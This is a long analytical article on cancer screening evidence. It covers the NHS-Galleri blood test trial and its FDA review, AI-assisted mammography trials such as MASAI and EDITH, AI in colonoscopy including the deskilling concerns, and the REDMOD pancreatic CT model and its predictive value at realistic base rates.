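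Published accounts of the trial differ on some details. The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint*, a report from a June conference, gives 142,942 participants aged 50 to 79 and a 20% fall in emergency diagnoses. These figures differ trivially from those above, which come from the trial's own paper. The differences over stage IV cancers matter more. On the NHS-Galleri website, Charles Swanton, one of the trial's two chief investigators, reported a reduction of more than 20% in an outcome specified in advance. That is true of the second and third rounds, but over the whole trial the reduction was 14%, and the confidence interval just reached no difference.

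### What the stage IV result is worth

The investigators regard the first round as unrepresentative because it found a backlog of existing cancers. It caught some at stage III, while similar cancers in the control group would have surfaced only later, at stage III or IV. A permanent programme would consist mostly of later rounds, in which late-stage cancers seemed to be falling. Other screening trials, including those for prostate cancer, took years to show their full effect. Sasieni and colleagues also argue that a combined count of stage III and IV cancers does not capture the benefit of finding a cancer at stage III instead of IV. This benefits patients with some cancers because surgeons can still try to remove the tumour.

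GRAIL had been more enthusiastic. As a publicly traded company, it had to announce the main result in February 2026, months before the full data came out. In the trade magazine CLP, its chief executive at the time, Bob Ragusa, called the trial the strongest evidence so far that such tests can shift the stage at which cancers are diagnosed across a population.

Richard Houlston of the Institute of Cancer Research in London disagreed, saying the researchers had presented the findings "far more positively than the overall results justify" (Ground News, *NHS trial of blood test offers 'genuine hope'*). The same report mentions concern that extra referrals would make it harder for the health service to meet its target for prompt cancer diagnosis.

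The criticism is fair, and the trial paper gives the reasons. The analysis plan set a fixed order for testing the endpoints and ended formal testing at the first failure. That was the primary endpoint, so the stage IV results are descriptive, and the paper warns against using their intervals as tests. The effect appeared to strengthen from one round to the next, but this might be chance, because the intervals for the three rounds overlap heavily.

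The later rounds also cannot be judged entirely apart from the first. A cancer that Galleri finds at stage III in the first year can no longer turn up at stage III or IV in the second. Part of the improvement in rounds two and three therefore comes from the same earlier diagnoses that worsened the result in round one. The third round has a further advantage because the researchers followed people for a median of 17 months after it, with no fourth test to bring more diagnoses forward.

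Even if the whole stage IV difference is real, it is small in absolute terms. The laboratory analysed about 197,000 samples, and the tested group had 53 fewer stage IV cancers among the 12 kinds, or one fewer for every 3,700 tests. At $700 a test, avoiding one stage IV diagnosis would cost $2.6 million, although a national programme would presumably negotiate a lower price. The effect on deaths depends on how much these patients' survival improves. If, to use invented figures, 85% of people with stage IV disease and 60% of those with stage III die of it, moving 53 people from stage IV to stage III would prevent about 13 deaths among 71,000 people.

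NHS England had planned a separate pilot programme in other parts of the country if the first-year results looked extremely promising. According to *The National Health Service–Galleri multicancer screening trial*, named officials could see a confidential report on the first year that left out late-stage cancers and deaths. NHS England decided not to go ahead with the pilot.

### The 237 extra cancers

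Doctors diagnosed cancer of any kind in 3,637 people in the tested group and 3,400 in the control group. Chance would rarely produce a gap of 237 between groups this large, so testing almost certainly caused most of it. The extra cancers could be ones that doctors have not yet found in the control group, or they could be overdiagnosed.

Lead time must account for some of the excess cancers. The last blood tests took place in July 2024 and the count ended a year later, but many tumours take longer than that to cause symptoms. In the American lung scan trial, most of the early excess disappeared with longer follow-up. In NHS-Galleri, the excess equals about a quarter of the 937 cancers that Galleri found. If the control group never caught up, that proportion would be the estimate of overdiagnosis, with a wide margin of error.

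Sasieni and colleagues expect overdiagnosis to be low. They cite a study in which patients whose early cancers the test could detect had no better survival than average for their disease, whereas harmless tumours would have raised survival. This is decent evidence, but it comes from case-control data, so it is weaker for tumours that only a blood test would have found. The result also raises a concern, because early diagnosis may help less with aggressive tumours, as the ovarian trial suggested.

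Researchers could test the control group's stored blood and see how many people with a signal were later diagnosed with cancer without anyone acting on the result. Neal and colleagues suggest testing these samples to measure accuracy over a longer period, and Sasieni and colleagues plan a separate analysis of overdiagnosis.

GRAIL says in *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026) that Galleri has detected about four to seven times more cancers than standard care alone. In England, the ratio of four compares cancers found by screening, 1,173 in the tested group and 290 in the control group. The ratio is large because existing screening programmes find only a small share of cancers. Doctors found most of the others anyway, after symptoms or by some other route, and the total number of cancers diagnosed was 7% higher in the tested group.

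The investigators will first repeat the late-stage analysis with another 12 months of data. They then plan to analyse deaths up to about mid-2027 and mid-2030, three and six years after the last trial visit, and publish the results later. The trial was too small to reliably detect a plausible reduction in deaths, so these results may not show whether the test saves lives either.

### The FDA panel and the new version

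GRAIL applied for FDA approval on 29 January 2026. According to FDA's *Molecular and Clinical Genetics Panel of the Medical Devices Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026), the intended use is "screening for the early detection of multiple types of cancer" in adults aged 50 or over. GRAIL (2026) told investors that the application focused on test performance and safety in 25,000 PATHFINDER 2 participants and in the first round of NHS-Galleri. ABC News reported that the FDA's review did not mention that NHS-Galleri had missed its main goal.

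The review covered a newer version of Galleri than the one used in the two trials, and the FDA considers it a completely different product. GRAIL ran the new version on frozen blood samples it had kept from the trial participants and compared the results with the earlier version's, a procedure known as a bridging study.

Bridging can show how often two versions agree, but not what would have happened to patients, because doctors acted only on the old version's results. If the new version flagged someone whom the old one had cleared, nobody looked for a cancer at the time. A tumour in that person might not be found for two years, and an analysis that stopped at one year would count the flag as a false alarm. The comparison therefore tends to make the new version look slightly worse than it is. But the new version may also miss some of the cancers behind the stage IV result in England, in which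 case that result would not fully apply to the test people can buy today.

An advisory panel of outside experts met on 23 September 2026, the day after the trial paper appeared. All ten voting members agreed that Galleri was safe. They voted six to four that it was effective, and seven to two, with one abstention, that its benefits outweighed its risks. The Cancer Letter's *FDA advisory committee votes in favor of Galleri approval* (2026) reported that the panel also wanted the claim of "early" detection removed, and that the FDA said it would not consider clinical benefit when deciding on approval.

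GRAIL says that most of the cancers Galleri finds are at earlier stages, but in NHS-Galleri only 39% of the cancers it found were at stage I or II. The share exceeds half only if stage III counts as early, and by then most of these cancers have spread at least to nearby lymph nodes or tissue.

The unanimous vote on safety was made without systematic data from NHS-Galleri on harm from the scans and biopsies that followed a referral. PATHFINDER 2 gives some reassurance here, since CLP reported from its early results that only 0.6% of participants needed an invasive procedure. Fewer than 1% of the people in either group of NHS-Galleri reported a side effect related to the trial, and none was serious. Most of the excess in the tested group was anxiety after a positive result.

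Doctors worry that a clear result will falsely reassure people, who will then skip a mammogram or a colonoscopy. Kelly (2026) reported in *Grail multicancer detection test wins FDA advisers’ backing* that panel members insisted the test should not replace recommended screening. NHS-Galleri cannot show how often people would skip screening, because participants with a clear result were not told about it and did not know whether the laboratory had tested their blood.

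Mogensen's *Blood test for multiple cancers clears crucial hurdle* reports the views of two outside experts. Colin Pritchard of the University of Washington said the test might help people at high risk, such as those with a family history of cancer, but that false alarms could lead to needless scans and biopsies in people at low risk. Ajay Goel of the City of Hope cancer centre called the vote encouraging but wanted longer-term evidence that the test reduces advanced cancers and deaths.

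The FDA does not have to follow its advisers. By early December 2026 it had not announced a decision, and GRAIL had told analysts in August that it expected approval in the first part of 2027, according to MedTech Dive. Approval could lead Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, and private insurers to pay for the test.

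## AI readers in breast and bowel screening

GRAIL has to show that Galleri does some good, because most of the cancers it looks for had no screening before. Makers of software that reads mammograms have an easier task. Randomised trials have already shown that mammography prevents deaths, so software that reads the X-rays at least as well as radiologists should preserve that benefit, and nobody needs to repeat a 15-year mortality trial. American clinics bought an earlier generation of this software without good evidence that it read mammograms that well.

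### The first reading software

In 1998 the FDA approved the first computer-aided detection program for mammograms, ImageChecker, made by R2 Technology. It looked for warning signs such as clusters of calcium specks and dense masses. The radiologist first read the mammogram without the program, then checked the places it had marked and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

Early results looked good. Freer and Ulissey (2001), in *Screening Mammography with Computer-aided Detection*, tried the program on 12,860 mammograms at a community breast centre. Radiologists found 41 cancers on their own and 49 after seeing the program's marks, and the share of women they recalled rose only from 6.5% to 7.7%. This design favours the software because the second look can only add cancers to the first, and a radiologist who knows it is coming may search less carefully the first time.

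Medicare began paying extra for computer-aided detection software in 2002, and by 2008 clinics were using it on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' mammograms. Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, studied 429,345 mammograms taken in ordinary practice at 43 American centres, seven of which started using the software during the study. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by 20%, while the number of cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms.

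*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) addressed two possible objections to the earlier results, that the radiologists were still learning to use the software and that the mammograms were on film. It compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists read with the software and 129,807 that they read without it, all between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without. Specificity was about 91.5% either way, and radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 in both groups. Among the 107 radiologists who had worked both ways, sensitivity was lower with the software. By then the software was costing Americans more than $400 million a year.

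The low rate of cancer among screened women probably explains much of the failure. The program typically put around two marks on a mammogram, and about four women in 1,000 had cancer, so radiologists saw some 500 false marks for each woman with cancer. They soon learned to dismiss them. Radiologists who trusted the program would have recalled far too many women and might have missed the cancers it left unmarked.

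Britain tried using the same technology to save labour. Two radiologists read each mammogram there, and Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), in *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography*, tested whether one radiologist with the software could replace them. Among women whose mammograms were read both ways, two radiologists found 199 of 227 cancers and one radiologist with the software found 198. The single reader recalled slightly more women, 3.9% against 3.4%. Despite the similar detection rates, the health service kept using two readers.

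### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

Newer programs learn from examples, as Galleri's classifier does. One is Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical and trained and tested on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. Swedish researchers used it in the MASAI trial, the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported the main result in *The Lancet* under the title *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

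Between April 2021 and December 2022 the researchers randomised 105,934 women attending routine screening at four sites. In the control group two radiologists read every mammogram, the usual practice in Europe. In the other group Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. AuntMinnieEurope's *Swedish group investigates how AI can enhance breast screening* described the plan before the trial. One radiologist would read mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two would read those scoring 10. Radiologists would recall the women in the top 1% of risk unless the software had made an obvious mistake. The software also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists, as ImageChecker had.

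This procedure accounts for the 44% cut in reading the trial reported. Transpara's scale is set so that each score goes to roughly a tenth of mammograms. If two radiologists read a tenth of the mammograms and one reads the rest, the average is 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of 2, which is 45% fewer.

Saving labour is worthwhile only if it does not lead to more missed cancers, so the primary endpoint was the rate of interval cancers. The researchers counted these until the next screening round, or for two years after the last round. The counts in the table come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which reproduced the journal's press release.

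| | AI and one or two radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| All breast cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

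### What "12% fewer" leaves out

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is better than the old one or acceptably close to it. The researchers decided in advance that AI would pass if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than the control group's. A 20% rise would have meant about one more interval cancer for every 2,800 women, and whether to accept that risk in return for nearly halving the reading workload is a judgement that statistics can't settle. The confidence interval extended to a rate 18% higher than the control group's, so AI passed narrowly.

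Most of the publicity reported this as a reduction. The press release stated that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12% in the years following". Femtech Insider carried ScreenPoint's claim that its product contributed to a 12% reduction in interval cancers. Independent experts also repeated the figure. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez called it a clinically relevant improvement.

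The 12% reduction is the difference between 82 and 93 interval cancers. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten. The data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, ranging from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. At face value, clinics would have to screen about 4,800 women with AI to avoid one interval cancer.

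The differences in dangerous cancers could also be due to chance. The AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), larger than two centimetres or more advanced (38 against 48), or of subtypes that tend to be more aggressive (43 against 59). All three differences favour AI, which is mildly encouraging, but the categories include many of the same women. Gommers and colleagues presented them as descriptive. Even the largest gap, 16 cancers, would occur by chance about one time in nine if AI made no difference.

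The trial could hardly have shown a statistically significant reduction in interval cancers, even with an excellent reader. Many of these cancers were too small to see, or did not exist, at the time of the mammogram, and according to ecancer only 20% to 30% could have been spotted. A perfect reader might therefore have prevented 19 to 28 of the control group's 93, and with numbers this small the gap had to reach about 25 to be significant. So the lack of a significant reduction isn't evidence against the software.

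Passing a non-inferiority test is still an achievement, because two radiologists per mammogram is a demanding comparison, and the older American software did not improve on even a single radiologist. But the margin applies to only one replacement. If a health service later replaces this program with a cheaper one, again allowing 20% more interval cancers, and then makes a third replacement on the same terms, interval cancers could rise by more than 70% in total even though every program passed its test.

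### The 65 extra cancers

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. In total, 65 more women in the AI group were diagnosed with breast cancer, so the overall rate of diagnosis was 18% higher. The reduced rate of diagnosis described in the press release applies only to the months between screening rounds.

As with Galleri, lead time probably explains some of the 65 extra cancers and overdiagnosis may explain others. Two years of follow-up cannot separate the two, so 65 is a rough upper limit on the overdiagnosis that the software added to what mammography already causes. That is about a fifth of the cancers found with AI.

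The types of cancer found are a clue to whether the extra cases were overdiagnosed. An earlier analysis of MASAI, in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reported that 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive and 23 were in situ, or still inside the milk ducts. In situ cancers are the most likely to be harmless, since some never spread. However, about half of the extra in situ cancers were of the highest grade, and none of the increase was in the lowest. The extra invasive cancers were mostly small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Screening aims to find such cancers, but overdiagnosed ones would look the same. The Mayo lung X-rays also found extra small, operable tumours.

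Overdiagnosis also affects sensitivity, which showed the clearest difference in the trial. The researchers calculated sensitivity by dividing the cancers found at screening by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers. If the 76 extra cancers were all harmless and AI had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have been 338 of 431, or 78.4%. More than two-thirds of the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% could therefore have occurred without benefit to any woman. That scenario is surely too pessimistic, but a rise in sensitivity is weaker evidence than it looks when the test itself changes how many people are diagnosed.

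Finding more harmless tumours raises a program's detection rate but does not improve its interval cancer rate, because harmless tumours cause no symptoms and so rarely become interval cancers. The interval cancer rate is therefore a reasonable guide to whether a reader is missing dangerous cancers, and MASAI, which measured it, is better evidence than the many studies that count only detections.

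The interval cancer rate remains a surrogate for deaths. Women with interval cancers do worse on average than women whose cancer was found by mammography, but part of that gap is length bias, and finding a fast-growing tumour a year sooner may not change its course. MASAI suggests that replacing some second readings with Transpara probably does not reduce the number of lives mammography saves, but no trial of this size could show whether AI saves more. According to Cambridge University figures in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, a report by 张 (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, British screening prevents about 1,300 deaths a year among 2.1 million women. At that rate, screening 53,000 women once would prevent about 33 deaths, and an AI reader that increased the benefit by a fifth would prevent about seven more.

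The trial also covered one country, one type of mammography machine and one AI product, and did not record race or ethnicity. Its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, which may matter a great deal. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with what they believed were an AI's suggestions, some deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. In MASAI, only one radiologist read each mammogram with a low score, so catching the software's mistakes depended on that one person.

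Results from ordinary practice agree with the trial on detection. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared about 260,000 women in Germany whose radiologists had used AI with about 200,000 whose radiologists had not. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled slightly fewer women when they used it. They chose when to use AI, so the two groups of women may have differed. Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026) reports that an evaluation in Scotland found 10.4% more cancers with AI, which could also cut workload by over 30%. The software's maker was part of the evaluation team. O'Hare, writing for Imperial College London, reports that a Google program found more cancers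 than human readers, with fewer false positives, in a study of 175,000 women.

### The EDITH trial

Britain is now running a much larger trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health). Cambridge University announced its start on 23 November 2026, with Cambridgeshire as the first area. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will cost £10 million and include nearly 700,000 women over three years. Fiona Gilbert, who led the 2008 trial of the older software, is one of EDITH's two leaders.

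The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), sets out a plan for 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres. On a randomly chosen third of clinic days, the usual two human readers will read the mammograms. On another third, AI will replace the second reader and look for cancers that the first one missed. On the rest, AI will read first and sort the mammograms, much as in MASAI, sending low-risk ones to one reader and high-risk ones to two. If the readers disagree about a recall, a third expert or a panel decides. That expert or panel also reviews every mammogram to which the AI gives a very high score.

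This design addresses several criticisms of MASAI. Each centre will use one AI product, chosen at random from an approved group. Towards the end, the researchers will run all the products on the same stored mammograms to see which works best with which machine. They will compare results by age, ethnicity, breast density and social class. If the software cannot read a mammogram, for example because of breast implants, two people will read it. The woman will still count in her assigned group, so the comparison will show how each system performs in daily use, including its failures.

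EDITH's choice of primary endpoints, the cancer detection rate and the recall rate, is weaker. The planners will look for at least one extra cancer per 1,000 women, a figure they took from MASAI, and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. The first analysis will come before the interval cancers are known. An AI program that found one extra harmless cancer per 1,000 women would pass, and would cause about 220 needless diagnoses in its third of the trial. Detection is an odd choice of main test, even in a screening programme that already works, after decades of trials in which more detection did not mean fewer deaths.

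Interval cancers are a secondary endpoint in EDITH, which should measure them more precisely than MASAI did. British women have a mammogram every three years, rather than every 18 months to two years as in Sweden, so more cancers have time to appear between rounds. Even at the Swedish two-year rate, each of the three groups would have nearly 400 interval cancers, about four times as many as in MASAI. A real 12% reduction would then be close to the smallest the trial could detect. But if enrolment ends in late 2028 as planned, the three-year count cannot be complete before late 2031.

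Women will take part unless they opt out. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells them that AI may cause more recalls and that most recalled women have nothing wrong. According to Cambridge's announcement, the health service will change its procedure only if the evidence shows AI is as safe and effective as current practice. The detection figures will be ready before the interval cancer figures, and a service short of radiologists will be under pressure to decide without waiting.

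### AI in colonoscopy

AI reading software is also used in bowel screening. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes any suspicious polyps (growths on the lining) during the same examination. Most bowel cancers begin as adenomas, a type of polyp that can turn malignant over many years. Removing adenomas prevents cancer, but most adenomas would never become cancerous, and small ones are the least likely to.

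The software analyses live colonoscopy video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. It helps doctors miss fewer polyps. Wallace, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Miss Rate of Colorectal Neoplasia*, gave 230 people two colonoscopies on the same day, one with AI and one without, in random order. In the first examination, doctors missed 15.5% of the adenomas found across both when they used AI, and 32.4% when they didn't.

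Many trials have now compared colonoscopy with and without AI. An early pooled analysis by Hassan, Spadaccini and colleagues (2021), *Performance of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy for adenoma and polyp detection*, broke down the results of five trials by adenoma size. AI raised the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy by 69% for those of 5 millimetres or less, 44% for those of 6 to 9 millimetres and 46% for those of 10 millimetres or more. Nearly all of the extra adenomas were small, because small adenomas are far more common than large ones, and the estimate for the large ones was very uncertain (from 4% to 106%).

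*Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection* (Soleymanjahi, Huebner and colleagues, 2024) had far more data, pooling 44 trials with about 36,000 patients. In the table, "advanced growths" means cancers, plus adenomas that are large or look threatening under the microscope.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma found | 44.7% | 36.7% |
| Adenomas found per 100 colonoscopies | 98 | 78 |
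| Advanced growths found per 100 colonoscopies | 16 | 15 |
| Patients with an advanced growth found | 12.7% | 11.5% |

Doctors using AI found about 20 more adenomas per 100 colonoscopies, of which perhaps one was advanced. They also removed almost 20 extra polyps that were not adenomas and had little or no potential to become cancer. The difference in the share of patients with an advanced growth was barely statistically significant.

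The best argument that a higher detection rate means fewer cancers comes from a comparison of 136 American gastroenterologists by Corley, Jensen and colleagues (2014). *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death* found that each extra percentage point in the share of patients in whom a doctor found an adenoma was associated with a 3% lower risk that a patient would later develop bowel cancer. If the eight-point increase from AI had the same effect, it would cut those cancers by about a fifth.

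But Corley and colleagues measured differences between doctors. A doctor who finds many adenomas probably also inspects the bowel slowly, looks behind its folds and insists on proper cleansing beforehand. Doctors with these habits find large and flat growths as well as tiny ones. The software can highlight only what the camera shows, so it cannot find a polyp behind a fold the doctor did not check. An increase in detection made up mostly of tiny adenomas may therefore prevent less cancer than the same increase from better technique.

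### Two guidelines, one body of evidence

In 2025 two panels reviewed this evidence and reached different conclusions. The BMJ's panel, in *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues), made a weak recommendation against routine use of AI. A weak recommendation means the panel thought most well-informed patients would decline AI but many would reasonably accept it. The American Gastroenterological Association's panel, in *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (Sultan, Shung and colleagues), made no recommendation either way.

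No trial has followed patients long enough to count cancers, so the BMJ's panel relied on a simulation by Halvorsen, Hassan and colleagues, *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer screening* (2025). It estimated that using AI for 10,000 people who had a screening colonoscopy would prevent about 11 bowel cancers and two deaths over ten years. In the simulation, AI also put more than 600 extra people into surveillance, meaning repeat colonoscopies because of what the doctor found. Each repeat involves a day of bowel preparation and a small risk of bleeding or a punctured bowel.

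On those numbers, about 300 people enter surveillance for each death prevented. The number of deaths prevented is less certain than the amount of extra surveillance, because it depends on the model's assumption about how much cancer the extra adenomas would have caused. The extra surveillance follows almost automatically, because guidelines set the date of the next colonoscopy partly by the number of adenomas.

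The panels reached different verdicts, but both accepted that AI finds more adenomas and both had little confidence that this prevents cancer. The BMJ panel thought that, for most people, a small, doubtful benefit did not justify a definite burden. The American panel thought the balance was too close and too uncertain to decide either way. The BMJ panel has the better argument for healthy people at average risk, since they would bear the burden, but a patient who fears cancer more than colonoscopies could sensibly choose AI.

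Doctors could keep using the software and still reduce the harm. If surveillance rules ignored one or two tiny adenomas, most of the extra findings would no longer lead to extra colonoscopies. Some countries have already relaxed their rules in this direction, and the simulated burden depends heavily on which rules a country follows.

### When the AI is switched off

Trials of AI colonoscopy compare examinations with and without the software, on the assumption that doctors' unaided performance does not decline. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) questioned this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021, after which the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with those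 from the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, in colonoscopies without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% (145 of 648). The fall of 6 percentage points (range 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software's prompts become less attentive and less motivated when they search without them.

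The study is observational, and something else may have changed at the same time. With AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients, below their earlier unaided rate. If only unaided skill had declined, examinations with AI should have found adenomas at least as often as the earlier unaided ones. Either constant use of the software made doctors less careful even while it was running, or the patients or working conditions were different in the second period. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in those three months, up from 795, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill.

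The finding still deserves a proper test, because a loss of skill would change the value of AI even if every trial of the software were accurate. Hospitals lose software to network failures, cyberattacks and expired contracts, and their patients then depend on the unaided doctor. A trial could randomise doctors, instead of patients, to a year with or without AI and then measure how well they all perform without it. Breast screening also lacks such a test. EDITH's researchers plan to record how readers behave and perform with each AI product, but the trial's registration does not mention retesting them without one.

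## AI that finds pancreatic and kidney cancer on CT scans

Software that reads mammograms is added to a screening programme that trials have already shown to save lives, but no such programme exists for pancreatic or kidney cancer. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises American doctors, recommends against screening adults for pancreatic cancer unless they are at high risk. *Artificial intelligence detection of pancreatic cancer*, a 2026 commentary, explains that the disease is rare and that false alarms can do harm. Anyone who sells AI for these cancers therefore has to show that finding them early helps patients.

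More than 85% of patients with pancreatic cancer learn of it after it has spread. Hospitals already scan many people's abdomens for other reasons, so software could check the pancreas on those scans at almost no extra cost.

### Reading the texture of a normal-looking pancreas

Medical Daily reported that an AI model called REDMOD (Radiomics-based Early Detection Model) detects pancreatic cancer up to three years early. Mayo Clinic researchers published the model in the journal *Gut* in April 2026. It looks for changes in texture that appear before any tumour is visible.

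A CT scan is a grid of numbers, each recording how strongly one point in the body absorbs X-rays. REDMOD outlines the pancreas automatically and measures how the numbers inside the outline vary, such as how alike neighbouring points are or how sharply brightness changes over a short distance. According to The ASCO Post's *AI Model Enables Earlier Detection of Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT Scans*, the researchers started with 968 such measurements per scan and kept 40. Most of the 40 come from copies of the scan filtered to exaggerate patterns of a particular size. The software combines the 40 into one risk score for the whole pancreas. Hall (2026), in *Can a Radiomic AI Model Facilitate Earlier CT Detection*, explains that the researchers could not train it to locate a tumour because none was visible on the scans.

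The cancer scans came from 219 people who later developed pancreatic cancer, and radiologists had originally read every scan as clear. The researchers compared them with scans of 1,243 people who did not develop the disease within three years. They trained REDMOD on 156 of the cancer scans and 813 of the controls, and tested it on the other 63 and 430. ScienceAlert reports that REDMOD flagged 46 of the 63 cancer scans, a sensitivity of 73%, and wrongly flagged 81 of the 430 controls, a specificity of 81%.

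Mayo Clinic's *AI identifies pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis, offering potential for earlier treatment* (2026) also reports a specificity of 87.5% on a public set of scans. That set had only 80 people, so the true figure for people like them could be from 78% to 94%. In an outside group of 539 people, specificity was again 81%.

### Where the 475 days come from

REDMOD's flags came a median of 475 days, or about 16 months, before diagnosis. That lead time depends mostly on when the patients were scanned. BMJ Group, which publishes *Gut*, reports that 40% of the 219 scans were taken 3 to 12 months before diagnosis, 35% were taken 12 to 24 months before, and 25% were taken more than 24 months before, up to about three years. If the dates were spread evenly within each band, the middle scan would have been taken between 15 and 16 months before diagnosis, close to the reported median.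 The same software would have produced a longer lead time on a collection of older scans, and the "up to three years" figure roughly matches how long before diagnosis the oldest scans were taken.

The researchers call what REDMOD detects stage 0 cancer. Nobody took tissue from these pancreases at the time of the scan, so nobody knows how many contained cancer cells then. In some people the texture may reflect inflammation or another condition that makes cancer more likely later. In that case, the finding could still be useful as a measure of risk, but it would not be an early diagnosis.

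Two abdominal radiologists read the same test scans and found 38.9% of the cancers, compared with REDMOD's 73%. For scans more than two years old the figures were 23% and 68%, although these rest on few cases. The comparison puts the radiologists at a disadvantage because the study included only cancers that radiologists had missed the first time. The radiologists also had higher specificity in some of the comparisons, so REDMOD may have found more cancers partly by flagging more scans. Both radiologists had only three years' experience after their residency.

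The PANORAMA study made a fairer comparison, testing a different AI system against 68 radiologists from 12 countries on contrast-enhanced scans. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a 2026 review, reports an AUC of 0.92 for the AI and 0.88 for the radiologists. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy person, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. REDMOD's AUC was 0.82, on the harder task of finding cancers nobody could see.

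### The same software at three base rates

The paper's title describes the test as a "low-prevalence setting". Cancers made up 13% of the test scans, which is low for a case-control study but enormously high for a hospital's ordinary scans. The formula for positive predictive value gives very different answers at realistic base rates. The middle column of the table assumes that one scanned adult in 1,000 has a hidden pancreatic cancer. The last uses a rate from Mayo Clinic's *Early Detection Initiative for Pancreatic Cancer (EDI)*: about 1% of people over 50 with newly developed diabetes are diagnosed with pancreatic cancer within three years. (The cancer can itself cause diabetes.)

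| | Test set | Adults scanned for any reason | Over 50 with new diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People scanned | 493 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Hidden cancers | 63 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cancers flagged | 46 | 73 | 730 |
| False alarms | 81 | about 18,900 | about 18,700 |
| Share of flags that are cancer | 36% | 0.4% | 3.8% |

At the higher specificity of 87.5%, the last two percentages become 0.6% and 5.6%. At 81% specificity, about one in five people scanned would need to have a hidden cancer for half the flags to be correct.

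If the AI flags a scan, the person's odds of having the disease rise nearly fourfold, while a clear result cuts them to a third. For someone with new diabetes, the risk goes from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 27 after a flag, or 1 in 300 after a clear result. This is informative, but most people would struggle to know what to do with it.

Mayo rightly intends REDMOD for the high-risk group, but its accuracy there is still unknown. The researchers matched controls to patients by age, sex and scan date, according to BMJ Group, which does not list diabetes among the matching factors. If diabetes changes the texture of the pancreas, REDMOD could flag far more than 19% of diabetics without pancreatic cancer. The age matching was also loose, with patients averaging 69 and controls 64. Ajit Goenka, the Mayo radiologist who led the work, told GI & Hepatology News in *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on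 CT* that nobody has yet tested the software in a group where pancreatic cancer is as common as it would be in actual use.

### An alarm with no tumour to treat

A positive predictive value of 3.8% does not by itself rule out a screening test. In the American lung trial, fewer than 4% of positive CT scans turned out to be cancer, and the scans still prevented deaths. But a positive result in that trial was a visible spot, which doctors could scan again in a few months and remove if it was growing.

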